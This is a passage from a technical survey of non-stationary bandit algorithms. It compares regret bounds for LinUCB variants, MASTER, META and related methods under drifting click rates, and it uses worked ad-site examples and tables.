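Choosing γ requires knowing ε, and knowing the total path length doesn't reveal how much of it falls in the current block. Hu and colleagues therefore run several copies of SquareCB.Lin+ with different guesses for ε, each twice the last, from 1/n up to the largest possible value. Blocks of 21,500 rounds need about 16 copies, and one of the guesses is within a factor of two of ε unless ε is below 1/n, when its effect is negligible. CORRAL, a bandit algorithm whose arms are other algorithms, picks one copy for each visitor and gradually favours those that get more reward. A copy that CORRAL rarely picks gets little data and learns slowly, which could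 make it look worse than it is. CORRAL's regret bound contains a negative term that grows in magnitude as a copy is picked less often, and this term cancels the extra regret from slow learning.

If each visitor sees one of K ads, a single algorithm, SupLinUCB, is enough. It is a version of LinUCB that sorts its data into stages, each with half the target width of the one before. For each visitor, it starts with all K ads and works through the stages. If a remaining ad's width exceeds the current stage's target, the site shows that ad and stores the result in that stage. Otherwise, the algorithm drops the ads that look clearly worse and moves to the next stage.

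The stages limit how much misspecification can distort an estimate. With n rounds of data, the distortion is at most about ε√n times the ad's width. In ordinary LinUCB, an ad can have a large width even when n is large, because the data may all concern other directions. In SupLinUCB, a stage with target width v collects only about d/v² rounds, and the site compares ads there only once their widths are below v. The product is then at most of order √d ε, ignoring logarithms. The resulting regret is of order

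√(dT) Λ + √d Λ^(5/6) P^(1/3) T^(2/3), with Λ = 1 + ln K.

With ten coordinates, this drift term is smaller than the one for SquareCB.Lin+ only when there are at most about four ads per visitor. With a hundred coordinates, the limit is about 200 ads.

Both theorems assume that the algorithm knows P and that the path of θ is fixed in advance. The theorem for SupLinUCB also assumes that the ads and their features are fixed in advance for every round. The theorem for SquareCB.Lin+ allows the set of ads to depend on what the site has already done, as long as the set is fixed before the site randomly chooses an ad for the current visitor. A site can therefore withdraw an ad after showing it to someone five times. The theorem doesn't cover visitors who tire of an ad and click on it less, because θ would then depend on the algorithm's choices.

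This limit comes from step 2, which requires the starting model and the misspecification to be fixed before the block begins. If θ could depend on the algorithm's random choices, so would the misspecification in later rounds, and the proof could no longer treat it as a fixed quantity.

For SquareCB.Lin+, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of d^(1/6), which is about 1.5 for ten coordinates. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether CORRAL is necessary or a single algorithm could adapt to the drift in each block. They prove regret bounds but don't test the algorithms on data.

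### Does LinUCB with forgetting really do worse?

For LinUCB with a window, weights or restarts, the proven bound still has exponents of 3/4 on T and 1/4 on P. In *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) study a weighted version that needs one matrix instead of two, as did the version in their 2023 conference paper. Their newer, simpler proof multiplies each round's features and noise by the square root of its weight, after which the standard confidence bound applies. Their regret is of order d^(3/4) P^(1/4) T^(3/4). The power of d is lower only because they account for the dimension when setting the discount factor, and they note that the two-matrix algorithm of Russac, Vernade and Cappé would benefit in the same way.

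The table gives each bound for ten coordinates, a million rounds and a path length of 1, with features of length at most 1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the stationary term.

| Algorithm | Condition on actions | Order of the regret bound | Value | Memory in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB with forgetting | Perpendicular directions | d^(2/3) P^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 46,000 | 46,000 |
| LinUCB with restarts, Zhao and colleagues | None | d^(7/8) P^(1/4) T^(3/4) | 237,000 | 1,800 |
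| LinUCB with weights, Wang and colleagues | None | d^(3/4) P^(1/4) T^(3/4) | 178,000 | 3,200 |
| SquareCB.Lin+ with CORRAL, Hu and colleagues | None | d^(5/6) P^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 68,000 | 21,500 |

These are upper bounds on regret, so the table doesn't rank the algorithms by performance. The correction changed a proof, not the algorithms. To show that LinUCB with forgetting is worse, someone would have to find environments in which its regret grows like T^(3/4) P^(1/4). Touati and Vincent conclude that their work shows forgetting isn't optimal for linear bandits, but they prove only an upper bound and earlier call the question open.

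Zhao and colleagues' sequence of nearly identical ads doesn't settle the question either, because they chose the ads by hand. After those 3,000 rounds, LinUCB overestimates the reward of an ad with features (1, 0) by 0.58, but it also gives the ad a bonus of about 3.3 under the same settings as before. It would therefore show that ad as soon as it became available, and ten displays would cut the error to about 0.06. A sequence like this can arise only if the available ads leave the site no better way to explore.

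Wang and colleagues show that the drift error for an ad is at most its width times √(dH) times the drift in the block. For the ads LinUCB shows, the widths add up to only about √(dH) per block, so these errors total at most dH times the drift, which is small enough for the T^(2/3) rate. The difficulty arises when LinUCB isn't showing the best ad, because that ad's width may stay large and drift may make its estimated reward too low by more than the bonus allows for. If the drift in each block were known, LinUCB could enlarge the bonus to match and reach T^(2/3) P^(1/3), though with a higher power of d. Adding the whole path length P to the bonus in every block would make the regret far too large. CORRAL's copies rely on guesses of this same unknown drift.

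In simulations, the methods with the weaker bound work well under drift. Zhao and colleagues ran 50 trials of 50,000 rounds with 20 ads and two coordinates. When θ jumped repeatedly during the first half, restarts and the sliding window had similar regret, lower than weighting's, and LinUCB without forgetting came last. When θ moved steadily around a half circle, weighting did best, though it took nearly twice as long to run. Zhao and colleagues set the memory to ten times the length given by their formula, so the experiment doesn't test the setting derived from the corrected bound.

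### Clicks and other curved responses

A linear model can predict a click rate below 0 or above 1. Generalised linear models avoid this by setting the mean reward to μ(⟨x, θₜ⟩), where μ is an increasing function. For clicks, the usual choice is the logistic function μ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1.

The slope of μ determines how much we can learn about θ from a click. For the logistic function, the slope at a click rate of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.0099 at 1%. Where the curve is flat, a large change in θ barely changes the click rate, so regret bounds grow with the ratio of the largest slope to the smallest, which is about 25 in this example.

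Faury and colleagues describe a separate error in early attempts to extend the linear results to drifting generalised models. The proofs assumed that the estimate of θ stays within the set of allowed parameters, where the smallest slope is known. Noise can push the estimate outside this set, and drift can push it further. This happened often in Faury and colleagues' simulations. Enlarging the set to include the estimate isn't a good remedy, because the slope ratio for the logistic function grows exponentially with the size of the set.

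In a stationary environment, the standard remedy is to project the estimate back to the closest allowed parameter. Under drift, Faury and colleagues measured the errors from noise and drift differently, and a projection that preserves one guarantee can break the other, so they designed a more complicated projection that handles both. Their regret bound is of order P^(1/3) T^(2/3) if the actions lie along perpendicular directions, and d^(9/10) P^(1/5) T^(4/5) in general, leaving out the slope factors.

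Wang and colleagues measure both errors the same way, so the simple projection works again. This improves the general bound to their linear algorithm's bound, d^(3/4) P^(1/4) T^(3/4), multiplied by k^(5/4)/c^(3/4), where k and c are the largest and smallest slopes. If click rates can be as low as 1%, that factor is about 5.6. For the logistic function and others whose slope changes gradually, they replace c^(3/4) with c^(1/2) by accounting for the slope at each past observation, which lowers the factor in this example to about 1.8.

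Wei and Luo's method also achieves the T^(2/3) P^(1/3) rate for generalised linear models when the action set is fixed. Hu and colleagues' theorems cover changing action sets, but only with linear rewards. Neither result gives that rate for a site that models clicks with a logistic curve and chooses from a different set of ads for each visitor.

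## Can an algorithm do as well without knowing the drift budget?

The best window depends on the drift budget B, and a poor guess at B can increase regret several-fold. An algorithm can avoid guessing in two ways. It can try several windows and learn from the rewards which works best, which adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the regret. Or it can look for signs of change and discard old data only when it finds them. In theory, the second approach matches the best rate for a known budget, but the thresholds in its most general version are so high that it detects no changes at realistic horizons.

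### A bandit that chooses the window

Cheung and colleagues call the first approach Bandit-over-Bandit, because one bandit algorithm chooses the window for another:

1. Cut the horizon into blocks of H = √(KT) visitors.
2. List some candidate windows between 1 and H, each at most about 2.7 times as long as the last.
3. At the start of each block, let Exp3 pick a window from the list.
4. Run sliding-window UCB from scratch with that window until the block ends.
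5. Rescale the block's total reward to lie between 0 and 1, and give it to Exp3 as the reward for that window.

With ten ads and a million visitors, there are about 316 blocks of 3,162 visitors each and ten candidate windows. Exp3 suits the upper level because the drift doesn't have to follow a pattern, so a window that does well in one block may do badly in the next.

The regret has three parts. Even with the best window w on the list, noise adds T√(K/w) and stale data adds wB. The third part comes from learning which window is best. Exp3's static regret over N rounds is of order √N when it has only a few options. Here it makes T/H choices, each yielding up to H clicks, so this part is about H × √(T/H) = √(HT).

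Short blocks keep this third part small, but no window can be longer than its block. If drift is so slow that the ideal window exceeds H, the best available window is H itself, and the noise cost is T√(K/H). This falls as H grows, while √(HT) rises. They are equal when H = √(KT), and each is then K^(1/4) T^(3/4). The full bound is of order

(KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + K^(1/4) T^(3/4).

In the example, the extra term is about 56,000 clicks, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a known budget of 1, the bound would be about 21,500, and in a fixed environment it would be 3,160. The extra term is larger than the known-budget bound until B exceeds (T/K)^(1/4), or about 18, so not knowing the budget raises the bound by the largest factor when there is little drift.

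If sliding-window UCB kept its data from one block to the next, it could use longer windows, but the proof would fail. Exp3's guarantee compares its reward with what it would have earned by always picking the best window. This comparison is valid only if a window's reward in a given block doesn't depend on Exp3's earlier picks. Without restarts, it would depend on them, because the window would contain displays chosen under other settings.

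### Testing discarded ads again

A site that restarts only after a real change can keep all its data while nothing changes. But it can detect an improvement in a discarded ad only by testing that ad, so it must set how often and how long to test.

Suppose ad B trails ad A by ε and may at some point move ahead by ε. Detecting this takes about 1/ε² displays of ad B, ignoring constants. Each display costs ε if nothing has changed, so a test costs about 1/ε clicks. If the site starts a test with probability p at each visitor, it loses about pT/ε clicks to testing over the whole horizon. An improvement goes unnoticed for about 1/p visitors, which costs ε/p. With M such improvements, the total is

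pT/ε + Mε/p.

This is smallest when p = ε√(M/T), and each part is then √(MT), whatever ε is. Suppose there is one improvement in a million visitors. If ε is 0.2, the site should run a test of 25 displays about every 5,000 visitors. If ε is 0.02, it should run a test of 2,500 displays about every 50,000. In both cases it loses about 1,000 clicks to testing and 1,000 to the delay.

Auer, Gajane and Ortner used this idea in their 2019 algorithm AdSwitch. After discarding an arm, AdSwitch schedules tests of it at random times, with short, frequent tests for large changes and long, rare tests for small ones. It uses the number of changes detected so far in place of the unknown total, L. AdSwitch therefore doesn't need L as an input, and its regret is of order √(KLT), up to logarithmic factors.

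*A New Algorithm for Non-stationary Contextual Bandits* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended this to contextual bandits, where the algorithm receives information about each visitor before choosing. Its algorithm has replay phases, in which it temporarily acts as it did at an earlier stage to check whether the environment has changed. It achieves regret of order √(KLT) or (KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3), whichever is smaller, without requiring L or B as input.

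### MASTER: one schedule for many algorithms

Both algorithms choose actions at random with carefully controlled probabilities, so their methods are hard to adapt to UCB algorithms. Wei and Luo designed MASTER to work with UCB algorithms and on many other problems. MASTER takes an algorithm for fixed environments, called the base algorithm, and runs copies of it on a schedule that lets it detect changes in the environment.

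In each round, the base algorithm must supply an optimistic estimate of the best mean reward. For UCB1, this can be the total (click rate plus bonus) of the ad it displays. Let ρ(t) be the base algorithm's average regret per round after t rounds in a fixed environment, which is about √(K/t) for UCB1. While the drift since the start is at most ρ(t), two conditions must hold with high probability:

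- The estimate is no lower than the smallest value the best mean has had since the start, minus the drift.
- Over the t rounds, the estimates exceed the rewards by at most ρ(t) plus the drift, on average.

Without drift, these are the two facts behind UCB1's regret bound.

MASTER avoids the T^(3/4) problem of LinUCB with forgetting because the conditions apply only while drift is small. In a linear model, drift can distort an ad's estimated reward by up to the ad's width times √(dt) times the drift. If the drift is below 1/√t, the distortion is at most √d times the width. This is about the size of LinUCB's ordinary bonus, so a somewhat larger bonus covers it.

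MASTER works in blocks whose lengths are powers of two. It divides each block of N rounds into equal intervals of length ℓ, once for each ℓ = N, N/2, N/4 and so on down to 1. In each interval, it schedules a new copy of the base algorithm with probability ρ(N)/ρ(ℓ), which is √(ℓ/N) when ρ(t) is proportional to 1/√t. The table shows some of the lengths for a block of about a million visitors.

| Length of copy | Intervals in the block | Chance of a copy in each | Expected number of copies |
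|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 4,096 | 256 | 1/16 | 16 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 1/64 | 64 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1/256 | 256 |

When copies overlap, the shortest one picks the ad and learns from the result. The others pause and later continue from where they stopped. Short copies can detect only large changes, but they do so quickly, so longer copies must not delay them.

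The schedule increases regret by no more than a logarithmic factor. A copy of length ℓ has regret of about √(Kℓ), and the block contains about √(N/ℓ) of them, so all the copies of one length have a total regret of about √(KN). This is the same as for a single run over the whole block, and there are only about log₂ N different lengths.

**The tests.** Let U be the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began. MASTER discards everything and restarts if either test succeeds:

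- **Test 1.** When a copy of length ℓ ends, check whether the average reward during its interval exceeds U by at least 9ρ̂(ℓ).
- **Test 2.** After t rounds of the block, check whether the optimistic estimates have exceeded the rewards by at least 3ρ̂(t) on average.

Here ρ̂ is ρ multiplied by 6(log₂ T + 1) ln(T/δ), where δ is the error probability. The multiplier allows for noise and for the many copies.

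The two tests correspond to the two ways UCB1 failed on the site with two ads. Test 2 checks for a decline like ad A's, which leaves the rewards well below the optimistic estimates. Test 1 checks for an improvement like ad B's. A new copy starts without the old data on ad B, so it soon finds the improvement and earns more than U, which should be impossible in a fixed environment.

If neither test succeeds, the next block is twice as long. After a restart, MASTER begins again with a block of one round. With UCB1 as the base algorithm, the regret is of order

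min{ √(KLT), (KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √(KT) },

up to logarithmic factors, and MASTER doesn't need to know L or B. No algorithm can improve on this order, even one that knows both.

For a base algorithm with stationary regret of order T^a, where a is above 1/2, MASTER's guarantee has the same exponents as periodic restarts with a known budget. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (Wang, 2022) applied MASTER to bandit convex optimisation with smooth, strongly curved functions. The main obstacle was that existing algorithms for this problem did not provide the optimistic estimate MASTER needs. For this estimate, Wang's algorithm uses its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks like 1/√t. It achieves regret of order B^(1/3) T^(2/3) without knowing B.

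### Thresholds that nothing can reach

Wei and Luo did not run any experiments. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculated when the two tests could succeed. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the difference that each test measures can't exceed 1. MASTER requires ρ(t) to be at least 1/√t, so the threshold in Test 1 is never below

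54 (log₂ T + 1) ln(T/δ) / √T.

For a million rounds this is 15.6, even with δ close to 1. It falls to 1 only at about 1.24 billion rounds, which Gerogiannis and colleagues give as the minimum horizon for the detection mechanism. The threshold in Test 2 is a third as high, so by the same inequality that test could succeed once the horizon reaches about 80 million rounds.

These figures are optimistic because they allow an error probability close to 1, which guarantees nothing. With δ = 1/T, the minimum horizons rise to about 6.8 billion rounds for Test 1 and 460 million for Test 2. With two arms and the function ρ that Wei and Luo propose for UCB1, Gerogiannis and colleagues put the minimum at 143 billion rounds. If the measured differences never exceed 0.1, the minimum is at least 313 billion.

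The regret bound has the same problem. With all its constants and logarithms, it is at least

24 (log₂ T + 1) ln T × √T × (1 + 15 ln T),

which exceeds T until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴. For a million visitors the formula gives 1.4 billion clicks, although the site can't lose more than a million. At any realistic horizon, then, MASTER's guarantee is empty. Its schedule still runs, but since no test succeeds, MASTER behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random and sometimes returns to its old data.

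### Simulations against quickest change detection

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with raising an alarm as soon as possible after a change while limiting false alarms. The detector that Gerogiannis and colleagues use, a generalised likelihood ratio test, considers every way of splitting an arm's rewards since the last restart into an earlier and a later part. For each split it computes

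n₁ kl(m₁, m) + n₂ kl(m₂, m),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of rewards in the two parts, m₁ and m₂ are their averages, and m is the overall average. The function kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how badly a click rate of q fits data with a click rate of p. If the largest value over all splits exceeds a threshold, the algorithm restarts.

On the site where ad A's click rate fell from 0.5 to 0.1 after about 500,000 displays, each display after the fall would add about 0.37 to this value. With a threshold of 30, the alarm would come about 80 displays after the fall. Hundreds of thousands of visitors after the fall, UCB1 was still showing ad A to most of them.

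Gerogiannis and colleagues simulated five arms for up to 100,000 rounds, with 4,000 runs per setting. The changes came at regular intervals or at random times. In one version, each change moved the means of a random number of arms by 0.1 to 0.4. In the other, each change made the worst arm the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05. The table gives the average number of changes that three of the algorithms declared when changes came at random times.

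| Expected changes in 100,000 rounds | Type of change | MASTER | GLRklUCB | QCD+UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Moves of 0.1 to 0.4 | 0 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| 10 | Worst arm takes a narrow lead | 0 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 316 | Moves of 0.1 to 0.4 | 0 | 99 | 104 |
| 316 | Worst arm takes a narrow lead | 0 | 45 | 79 |

GLRklUCB, by Besson and colleagues, combines the detector with forced exploration, which regularly samples every arm. QCD+UCB adds the same detector to ordinary UCB without forced exploration. Both missed most changes when changes were frequent or the new best arm had only a narrow lead, but the algorithms with detectors still had the lowest regret overall. MASTER's regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted with probability 0.05 in every round, and was higher when leads were narrow and changes frequent. MASTER also had higher regret than random restarts at a rate tuned to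 the true frequency of changes. It took about 3.3 seconds per run, while QCD+UCB took between 0.1 and 2.2 seconds with random changes.

MASTER's published thresholds are far too high to be reached in 100,000 rounds, so these simulations don't show how well its schedule would work with lower ones. Lowering them would invalidate the existing proof. The detectors have weaker guarantees than MASTER. Besson and colleagues assume changes are far enough apart to detect, and their theory covers means that stay constant between changes, not steady drift. Without forced exploration, QCD+UCB can miss an improvement in an arm it rarely plays. Its good results may depend on the test problems, where restarts were common and each one made UCB sample every arm again.

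### What adaptation costs when little changes

MASTER matches the best regret rate for a known drift budget because its tests add about √(KT) regret, and learning from noisy rewards can add that much even in a fixed environment. In an easier environment, the same tests can account for most of the regret. Zhang's noise-free example, in which one of n = K − 1 inferior ads may jump from g below the leading ad to g above it, gives the tradeoff up to constant factors.

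Suppose a site will accept a regret of at most r if nothing changes. Zhang proves that the smallest worst-case regret it can guarantee after a jump is of order

min{ gT, g√(nT) + g²nT/(r + gn) }.

A simple rule achieves this. For each visitor, the site tests a random inferior ad with probability p, the smaller of r/(gT) and √(n/T). Once it finds an improved ad, it shows that ad to everyone. The tests add gpT to the regret, and finding an improved ad takes about n/p visitors. The table shows the tradeoff for ten ads, a million visitors and g = 0.05.

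| Regret if nothing changes | Tests | Average wait to find an improvement | Clicks lost while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 90,000 visitors | 4,500 |
| 10 | 200 | 45,000 visitors | 2,250 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 9,000 visitors | 450 |
| 150 | 3,000 | 3,000 visitors | 150 |

Allowing more than 150 would not reduce the worst-case total, because the extra tests would add more regret than they prevented. The tradeoff is the same, up to constants, if the improved ad later returns to its old value.

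A site that knew that no ad would change could stop testing after trying each ad once. A site that knew one ad might improve would run about 3,000 tests. An algorithm that doesn't know the drift budget B can't do both, and Zhang shows that in some noise-free environment its regret must be at least of order (T/K)^(1/4) times the best rate for a known budget. The proven constant is 1/128, so the bound shows how the loss grows with T but is too small to be useful at a million visitors. For low but nonzero noise, the best achievable rate without a known budget is an open question.

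### Environments that react to the algorithm

AdSwitch, MASTER and Bandit-over-Bandit all assume an oblivious environment. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, prove that adapting to an unknown number of changes is impossible if the environment can react to the algorithm's choices.

In the construction, one ad is a safe choice with a click rate of 1/2 + 7Δ/8. Among the other ads, one hidden ad has a rate of 1/2 + Δ and the rest have 1/2. Finding the hidden ad takes on the order of K/Δ² displays. Once the site has shown ads other than the safe one about that many times, the environment picks a new hidden ad at random. The site therefore loses clicks while searching and never gets to use what it has learned. If the site shows only the safe ad, the environment stops changing, and the site loses an average of Δ/8 clicks per visitor.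 Telling the site when each change happens doesn't help.

Suppose an algorithm has regret of order C√(KT) against any benchmark that switches ads at most once. Marinov and Zimmert show that for any number of switches S above order C², some reactive environment gives it regret of order (S/C)√(KT), or T if that is smaller, against the best sequence with S switches. With ten ads, a million visitors and S = 100, an algorithm with C = 1 can lose on the order of 316,000 clicks. Setting C = 10 reduces this to 31,600, but raises the bound for a single switch from 3,160 to 31,600. The best choice of C therefore depends on S, which the algorithm doesn't know.

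The result also explains why Bandit-over-Bandit fails here. Exp3 can handle rewards that depend on its past choices, but not on its current one. In a reactive environment, the clicks in a block depend on the ads that sliding-window UCB shows, which depend on the window that Exp3 has just picked.

Few real environments would react this precisely, because the environment would have to change just as the site is about to learn something useful. A competitor that copies every successful ad would have a somewhat similar effect.

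### Static and dynamic regret together

Static regret is never larger than dynamic regret, so MASTER's static regret is also at most of order √(KLT). But Exp3, which never discards or discounts old observations, guarantees static regret of order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, for any sequence of rewards. Qian and Wei (2026) ask whether one algorithm can achieve both √(KT) static regret and √(KLT) dynamic regret in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*.

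The two goals seem to require different amounts of testing. For a fixed number of ads, the site generally has to test neglected ads at a rate of about √(L/T) to keep dynamic regret low, but any rate above about 1/√T can push static regret over its limit. Qian and Wei prove that this conflict is unavoidable in a reactive environment, where the product of the two regrets is at least of order LT even with two ads, no noise and a known L.

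In an oblivious environment, an algorithm may still be able to do as well without knowing the drift budget, because finding an improvement can make static regret negative. In one paper's introductory example, ad A always pays 1/2. Ad B pays 0, except during one stretch of each epoch of √T visitors, lasting at most half the epoch, when it pays 1. With a million visitors, there are 1,000 epochs of 1,000 visitors each. In each epoch, the site can either stay with ad A or test ad B with probability T^(−1/4), about once every 32 visitors, and show ad B for as long as it pays.

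If the spell lasts 200 visitors, staying with ad A gives a dynamic regret of 100 and a static regret of zero. Testing gives a dynamic regret of at most about 32 and a static regret of at most −68. If the spell lasts 20 visitors, staying with ad A gives a dynamic regret of 10, while testing could add up to 22 to the static regret. So the site should test when spells are long, and can safely stay with ad A when they are short.

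The site doesn't know the lengths in advance, so Qian and Wei use Blackwell approachability, a method for keeping several running totals low at once. The site estimates both kinds of regret, gives more weight to the one that is growing, and adjusts its probability of testing in the next epoch. In this example, static regret is then of order √T (about 1,000) and dynamic regret is of order T^(3/4) (about 31,600). A reactive environment could prevent these rates by ending each spell as soon as the site found it.

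Their full algorithm achieves regret bounds of √(KT) and √(KLT), up to logarithmic factors, in every oblivious environment without noise, provided it knows L. The best earlier result was Bandit-over-Bandit's static regret of order K^(1/4) T^(3/4). Whether the new bounds can be achieved with noisy rewards, or without knowing L, is an open problem. Noise increases the number of displays needed to detect a change, and their method could no longer keep static regret at √(KT).

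## Is total drift the right quantity to bound?

The drift budget B includes every change in click rates, whether or not it affects which ad the site should show. Suppose a site shows each of a million visitors one of two ads. Ad A has a click rate of 0.6 and ad B has 0.4, but both rates fall by 0.2 for every second group of 500 visitors, perhaps because those visitors arrive at night. The total drift is about 400, and the number of segments L is 2,000. Leaving out constants, the bound based on B allows a regret of 93,000 clicks, and the bound based on L allows 63,000. Yet ad A is always ahead by 0.2, so always showing it would give zero regret.

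Forgetting old data does harm here. With a drift budget of 400, the formula for the best window gives 146 visitors. With so little data, sliding-window UCB shows ad B to about a quarter of visitors and loses roughly 50,000 clicks.

*Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) points out that total drift can grow in proportion to T while the best arm stays the same. Counting only changes of the best ad would exclude such drift, but it would include changes too brief to matter. If ad B's click rate is 0.05 higher than ad A's for 100 visitors, a site that keeps showing ad A loses only five clicks.

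### Significant shifts

Suk and Kpotufe count a change only when the site has no ad left that it could have kept showing at little cost. Let δₜ(a) be the regret from showing ad a in round t, which is the best click rate in that round minus the ad's own. Ad a has significant regret on the interval from s₁ to s₂ if

Σₜ δₜ(a) ≥ √(K(s₂ − s₁)), with t running from s₁ to s₂.

The right-hand side is the order of regret from learning in a fixed environment of that length. Below this level, staying with the ad adds no more regret than starting again. An ad is safe while it has no significant regret on any interval since the last significant shift. A significant shift occurs as soon as no ad is safe, and all ads then count as safe again.

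With two ads, a constant gap of g becomes significant after about 2/g² visitors. On the site where ad A fell from 0.5 to 0.1 while ad B stayed at 0.3, the significant shift comes about 50 visitors after the fall. A lead of 0.05 would have to last about 800 visitors to make the other ad unsafe. Shorter leads can add up, though. If a lead of 0.05 switches between the two ads every 500 visitors, each has an average regret of 0.025 per visitor, and both are unsafe after about 3,200 visitors. When both ads rise and fall together, ad A has no regret, so there is no significant shift.

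An ad can be safe without ever being the best one. Suppose one of three ads always trails the leader by 0.001 clicks per visitor. Over a million visitors it loses 1,000 clicks, which is below the threshold of 1,732, so it stays safe even if the other two keep taking the lead from each other.

### How META tracks the gaps

MASTER compares rewards with optimistic estimates, so a fall in every click rate could trigger a restart. Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, compares the ads with one another:

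1. Begin with all K ads active, and show each visitor an active ad chosen at random.
2. After each visitor, estimate the gap between ads a′ and a as the number of active ads times (click on a′ − click on a). An ad that the site didn't show counts as zero.
3. Drop ad a if, for some rival a′ and some interval of n visitors, these estimates add up to more than ln T × √(C₀Kn), where C₀ is a constant. (If n is below K, K² replaces Kn.)
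4. At random times, start a replay, which makes all K ads active again for m visitors, where m is a power of two. When s visitors have passed since the last restart, a replay of length m begins with probability 1/√(ms).
5. Keep a master list of the ads that neither the main run nor any replay has dropped since the last restart. When the list is empty, restart.

The multiplication in step 2 corrects for the display rates, as the division in Exp3 does. If every click rate falls by 0.2, both parts of the estimate fall by the same amount on average, so the estimated gap doesn't change.

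Significant regret compares an ad with whichever ad is best in each round, while step 3 compares it with one fixed rival. Suk and Kpotufe show that a fixed rival is enough. In the phase between two significant shifts, some ad is the last to become unsafe, and its regret over the phase is small. META's regret is therefore also small if it loses little compared with that ad.

As with MASTER's schedule, the replays of each length add regret of order √(KT), and only about 20 lengths are possible for a million visitors.

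If the phases have lengths n₀, n₁ and so on, META's regret is at most

C ln³T × Σᵢ √(K nᵢ),

where C is another constant. The algorithm is not told when the shifts occur or how many there are. At a million visitors ln³T is about 2,600, which makes the guarantee empty even if C is 1. Suk and Kpotufe mention a changed threshold that replaces ln³T with ln K × (ln KT)^(3/2), or about 38 for two ads. Detection is also slower than the definition suggests. With C₀ = 1, a gap of 0.2 between two ads takes about 9,500 visitors to reach the threshold in step 3, and the proof may need a larger C₀.

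### Why this bound covers both older rates

The sum of √(K nᵢ) over M phases is largest when the phases have equal length, in which case it is √(MKT). A significant shift requires the best ad to change, since an ad that stays best has no regret. M is therefore at most the number of segments L, which gives the rate √(KLT).

The rate based on B follows from the drift that each shift requires:

1. Take a phase of n visitors that ends in a significant shift, and let a be the best ad at the end.
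2. Ad a is unsafe, so at some point in the phase it trailed another ad by at least √(K/n). Otherwise its regret could not have reached the threshold on any interval.
3. To take the lead, ad a had to close that gap. The two click rates together moved by at least √(K/n), so the phase used at least ½√(K/n) of the budget.
4. If M equal phases fit within the budget, then M × ½√(KM/T) ≤ B, so M is at most (4B²T/K)^(1/3).
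5. Putting this M into √(MKT) gives (2KB)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Hölder's inequality extends the argument to unequal phases, and the unfinished last phase adds at most √(KT). On the site where both ads rise and fall together, there is only one phase, so the sum is 1,414 instead of 93,000.

Regret can be lower still if one ad stays safe throughout. Suk (2024), in *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, studies an algorithm that drops ads and never replays them. Under a slightly stricter definition of safety, its regret in this example is of order ln T / 0.2, or about 69 clicks. This doesn't contradict the theorem that low stationary regret means slow detection, because the theorem's proof uses a change that makes a neglected arm the best for long enough that no arm is safe. A site using this algorithm would have no protection against such a change.

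The same idea works for a continuous range of actions, such as prices between 0 and 1. In a Lipschitz bandit, the mean rewards of two actions differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. A seller can divide the range into K bins and treat each bin as an arm. Learning which bin is best adds √(KT) to the regret, and ignoring differences within a bin adds up to about T/K. With K = T^(1/3), both terms are T^(2/3), which is the rate for the stationary problem.

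*Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) extends significant shifts to this setting and proves regret of order M^(1/3) T^(2/3) for M phases and B^(1/4) T^(3/4) for total drift B. Periodic restarts with a known budget would give the second rate. The block construction gives a lower bound of order L^(1/3) T^(2/3), because each of the L blocks now adds regret of order (T/L)^(2/3).

### Slow drift and smooth drift

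A site might know that click rates never jump. *On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems* (2018) assumes that the change in each round is capped at order T^(−κ) for a known κ. If no click rate moves by more than c per visitor, the total drift is at most cT, and the rate based on B becomes (Kc)^(1/3) T. With ten ads, a million visitors and a cap of one millionth, this rate gives about 21,500 clicks, the same as for a budget of 1.

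The cap doesn't improve the exponents any further. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proves the T^(2/3) lower bound again using click rates that change continuously. An advantage that rises and falls steadily within a block is about as hard to find as one that appears in a single step, and requires a similar amount of drift.

A limit on how suddenly the slope can change does help. Jia and colleagues argue that such a limit is realistic for gradual changes in temperature, economic conditions or seasonal demand. With time rescaled so that the horizon runs from 0 to 1, and for a whole number β, the drift is β-Hölder with coefficient λ if the (β − 1)th derivative changes by at most λ times the elapsed time. So β = 1 limits the slope and β = 2 limits the curvature. A click rate that falls steadily and then abruptly starts to rise meets the condition for β = 1 but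 not for β = 2.

Suk proves that if each ad's gap to the best ad changes in this way, the minimax regret is of order

√(KT) + T^((β+1)/(2β+1)) λ^(1/(2β+1)) K^(β/(2β+1)),

up to logarithmic factors and never more than T. The block construction explains the exponent. An advantage of √(K/H) stays hidden for a block of H visitors. For it to appear and vanish within the block, λ must be at least of order √(K/H) × (T/H)^β. A larger β makes short blocks need a much larger λ, so fewer changes fit into the horizon. Solving for H and putting the result into T√(K/H) gives the second term.

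The table shows the second term for ten ads, a million visitors and λ = 1, without constants and logarithms.

| β | Exponent of T | Regret in clicks | Shortest hard block, in visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 21,500 | 21,500 |
| 2 | 3/5 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 7,200 | 193,000 |
| 10 | 11/21 | 4,200 | 578,000 |

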